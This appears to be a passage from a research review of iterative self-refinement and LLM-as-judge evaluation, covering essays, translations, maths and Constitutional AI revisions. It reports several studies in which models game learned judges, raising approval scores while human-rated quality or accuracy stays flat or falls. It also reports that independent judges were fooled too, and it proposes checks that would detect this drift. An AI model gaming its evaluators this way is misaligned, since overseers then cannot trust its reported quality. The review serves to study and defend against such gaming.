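|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 100 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
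| 1 | 150 | 6.4 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 200 | 6.6 | 1.0 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 250 | 6.6 | 1.5 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 300 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 350 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 |

The judge approves all five revisions, although people would have stopped after the second. By the end, the judge's score has risen by 2.5 points, but people rate the final answer no higher than the draft.

If the judge was trained on answers of 100 to 200 words, testing it on held-out pairs would not reveal the problem. People prefer the longer answer everywhere in that range, so its choices would match theirs on every pair. It would start to go wrong only in round 3, when the revisions become longer than any answer in its training data.

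Other biases work the same way. Wahi cites a real system in which revising a prompt raised the share of explanations a judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision had added vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

### Essays scored by people in every round

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) compared a model's scores with people's scores over five rounds of revision. They started from 23 students' college application essays. One copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and wrote feedback, and another copy used the feedback to rewrite it. They repeated the experiment with GPT-4. Three people scored each version with the same rubric, and nobody saw two versions from the same chain of revisions. The raters were native English speakers who had humanities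 degrees or taught humanities.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores started close to the human scores, then rose well above them and levelled off. The human scores fell in the last round. People strongly agreed with the judge only on grammar and punctuation, which kept improving. Human scores for depth, detail and style either levelled off after one revision or fell in the last few.

An essay printed in the paper shows that a revision may need to change very little to earn a higher score. The student wrote that the wind was so loud that "I could barely hear the occasional car". In the first revision, the wind was "drowning out the occasional passing car". The rest of that revision also mostly reworded the original and added no new events, but the judge raised the score for detail from 5 to 8.

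Pan and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 score each essay separately, without the earlier versions and feedback. These scores stayed near the human ones, so the model could judge the essays fairly well without that history. Inside the loop, the judge's scores clearly differed from the human ones when the judge and the author saw the same number of earlier rounds, and the gap was wider with three rounds visible than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant, though with 23 essays per setting a moderate gap could have gone undetected.

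GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but less severely. People scored the essays lower than GPT-4 did in the middle rounds, but their scores were rising by the end, so a stronger model may benefit more from the same loop.

### Translations that score well and stay wrong

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had six models score and revise their own work for up to ten rounds. The tasks were translation, maths, and writing a passage that included about 30 given words. Each translated sentence starts at 0 and loses 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major error, down to a minimum of −25. One graduate student scored 50 Yoruba-to-English examples for each of three models.

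| Model | Human score before revision | After 10 rounds | Model's own score before revision | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 | −15.1 | −6.9 | −0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 | −21.9 | −2.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemini | −17.3 | −18.3 | −8.9 | −0.7 |

All three models scored their own final translations as almost perfect, but the human rater found that none had improved noticeably. In one example, the original sentence describes four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's first translation has four rats that "have developed diabetes", and its second revision repeats the mistake in slightly different words. GPT-4 raised its own score from −11 to 0, while the human score was −11 for both.

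The procedure explains part of the growing gap. Xu and colleagues kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version, so the score could never fall, and scores that were too high by chance were not corrected. Scoring the final translations again in a new session would have shown how much of the gap came from these chance errors.

However, the models also seem to favour text in their own style. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to paraphrase another system's translations, the paraphrases scored lower than the originals on BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference translation. But all three models rated the paraphrases more generously, relative to measured quality, than they had rated the originals. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the originals.

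Revision made the translations more fluent and easier to understand, according to another automatic measure. So a reader who doesn't know Yoruba might prefer the tenth version, even though it is just as wrong as the first. Human preferences are a good standard for accuracy only if the people judging can check the accuracy themselves.

Accurate external feedback helped. Xu and colleagues had a separate model compare each translation with a reference and report where the errors were and how serious they were, without correcting them. The translations steadily improved on BLEURT over five rounds, and the human score for the sentence about the mice rose from −11 to −1 in two revisions. Model size also helped, as the largest Llama 2 model's overestimates stopped growing after about five rounds, while those of the two smaller models continued to grow.

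### Newer models

The models in these two studies are about three years old. Work from 2025 and 2026 is more encouraging in some ways, but few studies have people rate every round of revision.

Newer models do not seem to resist correction just because a draft is their own. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) used drafts that broke an instruction, such as "write only in capitals", and edits that a program had confirmed would fix them. Across 85 drafts and four mid-tier models, the model that wrote the draft rejected the fix 15.3% of the time, while a different model shown the same draft rejected it 20.4% of the time. This difference could be due to chance. The test did not cover style or argument, where a model has more room to favour its own way of writing.

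The main difficulty may be knowing what to change. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in fields from law to maths and let them revise their answers for up to five turns. GPT-4.1 scored the answers against checklists of about ten items each. Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When told which checklist items it had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 raised its score from 18.7% to 98.4%. Because that feedback came from the scoring checklist, the gain shows that the model could follow precise corrections, but not that it would satisfy a reader with other priorities.

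A reward model trained on skilled editing can pick revisions that people prefer. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained one on about 1,000 passages that professional writers had edited. They had language models write 100 drafts and 20 revisions of each. Nine professional writers ranked three versions of each passage without using the reward model. The revision with the highest reward had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for a randomly chosen revision and 2.26 for the draft. The random revisions came only from those that the reward model had scored at least as high as the draft, so unfiltered revisions might have done worse.

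This was a single round. Individual writers agreed with the judge 80% of the time when its scores for two versions differed by more than 3 points, but only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less. Later rounds often make small changes, so even a good judge may do little better than chance at deciding whether to accept them.

Ordinary language models were worse judges of writing. On Chakrabarty and colleagues' benchmark of human judgements, GPT-4o agreed with people 40.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, while their best reward model reached 74.3%. GPT-4o did particularly badly when comparing a person's text with a model's. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found a similar disagreement about research papers. In 15 pairs where language-model reviewers strongly favoured the machine-written paper, people chose the human-written paper 56.7% of the time and the machine-written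 one 33.3%. Those pairs were the most extreme cases, so the usual disagreement is probably smaller.

In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had revised once, especially for clarity, but they preferred the original in a substantial share of cases. Repeated revision is riskier. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), answers became wordier when a model kept revising with no judge to reject bad versions, and the ninth answer beat the sixth only 40% of the time.

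### Harmlessness and helpfulness over four revisions

Revision may also improve some of the qualities people prefer while worsening others. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The model criticised its answer according to one of 16 written principles, chosen at random, and then rewrote it. It did this four times for each prompt.

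Bai and colleagues trained three 52-billion-parameter preference models entirely on human comparisons, one for harmlessness, one for helpfulness and one for both. These models scored the draft and each revision. The harmlessness and combined scores rose with every revision, while the helpfulness score fell.

The judge may have been right even though helpfulness fell. In the paper's example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The first answer recommends an app, and the revision advises against the idea. The revision is less harmful but also less helpful to the person who asked. A developer who tracked only the combined score would not have noticed the fall in helpfulness.

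Whether people would have seen a benefit from all four revisions is less certain. Bai and colleagues warn that their preference models' scores become less reliable at high values. They read samples themselves and found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, but later improvements were less obvious. Crowdworkers compared the models that Bai and colleagues later trained, not the successive revisions.

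The standard people used to compare answers also changed during this research. Bai and colleagues suspect that their older comparisons had trained preference models to reward evasive answers. For the new tests, they told crowdworkers that when two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained its objections. A judge model trained on earlier comparisons will keep applying the old standard until someone retrains it.

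### Why fresh drafts do not fix a flawed judge

A reviser that exploits a flawed judge may get excellent scores on both fixed drafts and its own, so only people or an independent check will reveal that its answers are no better. Covariate shift in the reviser is a different failure, because a good judge would detect it by giving lower scores when the model revises its own drafts.

Training a reviser on its own drafts can fix covariate shift. But if the reward comes from a learned judge, this training also gives the reviser thousands of chances to learn what the judge overrates. Stored human labels don't provide those chances, although a model can still learn the raters' biases from them.

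Researchers can measure this effect in maths because they can hide the answer key from the judge and check the solutions against it afterwards. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on its own fresh solutions to school maths problems. A larger language model judged each solution without seeing the right answer, and its verdict was the reward. The table shows results on 200 new problems before training and after 150 steps.

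| Judge's parameters | Answers accepted before | Accepted after | Answers right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% | 100% | 33% | 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% | 91% | 33% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% | 58% | 33% | 33% |

All three judges accepted more answers after training, but accuracy never rose. One accepted solution was correct until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Training with the strongest judge did less damage but produced no gain. This small model did not clearly improve when Wang rewarded correct answers either, so the judge can't fully explain its lack of progress. A model three times its size improved by 5.4 points with that reward, but showed no detectable gain under any judge.

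These models wrote solutions from scratch and did not revise drafts, but they trained on their own current output throughout, so fresh data does not protect against a flawed judge. Bai and colleagues saw something similar in conversation. When they trained too long against a preference model, their model began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to provocative prompts.

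A small amount of reliable feedback might prevent the worst of this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's accuracy collapsed late in training while the evaluator's reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the right answer for 1% of prompts prevented the collapse. Human preferences are noisier than maths answers, so a reviser trained on preferences would probably need human labels for a larger share of prompts.

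### Checks that would reveal the drift

The most direct check is to have people compare each revision with the version before it and with the original draft. In the length example, people who compared only the fifth revision with the draft would call it a tie, and the developer would miss that the second revision was better than both. The raters should not know which version came first, and they need enough time and expertise to notice factual errors. An 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 preference requires about 200 independent comparisons per round, and the same chance of detecting a 55–45 preference requires nearly 800. A developer can spread these comparisons over many questions and collect them at intervals during training.

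A judge that played no part in training is cheaper and can score every answer. Choi and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4 this way to test SRPO's summaries. But a second judge may share the first one's weaknesses. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to produce maths answers that it would itself approve, with most of its written reasoning suppressed. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. The share of its wrong answers accepted by judges that played no part in the training also rose, from 48% to 57% for a Llama model and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model. Requiring Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all to approve an answer still let through 55% of the wrong ones.

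Changing the judging method helped more than replacing the judge. When Zhou made the judge commit to its own answer before using the candidate's, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution. A summary has no single right answer to commit to, but a judge could list the source's main points before reading the summary. Developers would need to test this against human ratings, ideally on text from the latest round, because a judge's agreement with people on first drafts is weak evidence that it will agree with them on later ones.

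Logging each version's length would have made the bias in the example obvious immediately, because the answer more than tripled in length while people's ratings returned to their starting level. But length alone is not a reliable warning. In *CLEAR* (2025), language models shortened arguments in most of the collections tested and lengthened them in one. The wrong answers that fooled Zhou's judge became shorter on average during training.

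The log should therefore also track meaning. A developer can list the claims, names and numbers in the original draft, mark which ones each revision keeps, changes or drops, and check any new claims against the source. In the essay that Pan and colleagues print, a student admits to having "forced" teammates to attend practice, and the first revision changes the word to "coerced". A judge of style may approve of this change even though the student might not.

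Comparing each version with both the original and the previous version is safest, because small changes add up. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that distortions accumulated when models repeatedly translated documents into other languages and back, though making sampling less random and prompts stricter reduced them. The log also needs to be detailed enough to show small losses. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased medical notes five times, each time starting from its previous version. The notes remained just as useful for predicting whether a patient would return to hospital, but became steadily less useful for assigning diagnostic codes, which depend on finer clinical details.
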